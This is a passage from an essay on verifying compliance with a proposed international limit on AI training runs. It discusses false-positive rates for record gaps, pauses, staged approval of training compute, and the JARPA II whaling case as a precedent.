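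In an invented example, inspectors check 1,000 facilities, 50 of which are cheating, and every cheating facility leaves a large gap in its records. If 40 percent of the honest facilities also leave one because their scientists keep poor notes, 380 honest facilities have gaps, and presuming guilt from a gap would be wrong about 88 percent of the time. If better record-keeping cut that share to 5 percent, about 48 honest facilities would have gaps, and about half of the facilities with gaps would be cheating. Even then, a gap would justify further inspection, but not a finding of guilt.

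The fairness of a presumption therefore depends on whether operators knew in advance which records to keep and could afford to keep them. A three-person laboratory might not be able to afford it. An agreement could set a mild penalty for missing records and a severe one for a prohibited run.

### Between approval and refusal

Reviewers usually have options between believing a facility and accusing it, and the MIRI draft provides several. Inspectors may approve a mid-sized run, refuse it or require changes to it, and the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. A government that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. These options make the draft more lenient in practice than its presumption suggests.

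The draft provides for pauses because of what a model can do, but pauses would also suit cases where the evidence is in doubt. A pause destroys little work because training programs save checkpoints. If two governments took a week to examine the facility's data, leaving its 2,000 chips idle would waste about $1 million of computing at $3 per chip-hour. That is a real cost for a research budget, and a hostile government might demand pauses just to slow down a competitor, so an agreement would need a deadline after which the run could resume.

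Approval in stages might avoid most disputes. The whaling judges hinted at this when they asked why Japan had not kept to its earlier limit of 440 minke whales during the first two years of JARPA II, which were supposed to test whether the programme was feasible. For the facility, the first stage could be 10^23 FLOP, which its chips would reach in about a day and a half and which is slightly more than the scaling law's optimum for a ten-billion-parameter weather model. To continue, the facility would have to show that the forecasts were still improving, or name the data that justified going on. A dishonest team would have to invent a new explanation at each stage, while an honest one would already have this information because it would want to know whether to keep spending money.

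Staged approval is no use once a run is over, as it is in the invented case. The partner might accept the part of the claim that the records support and treat the rest as unresolved. The two governments could lock the final weights in a trusted cluster while inspectors repeat segments of the run, and require live monitoring of the facility's next large project. If the explanation still failed, they could follow the court's example and withdraw permission for that programme without declaring that anyone had lied. Japan accepted such a ruling and stopped JARPA II, but an official finding of fraud might have been much harder for it to accept.
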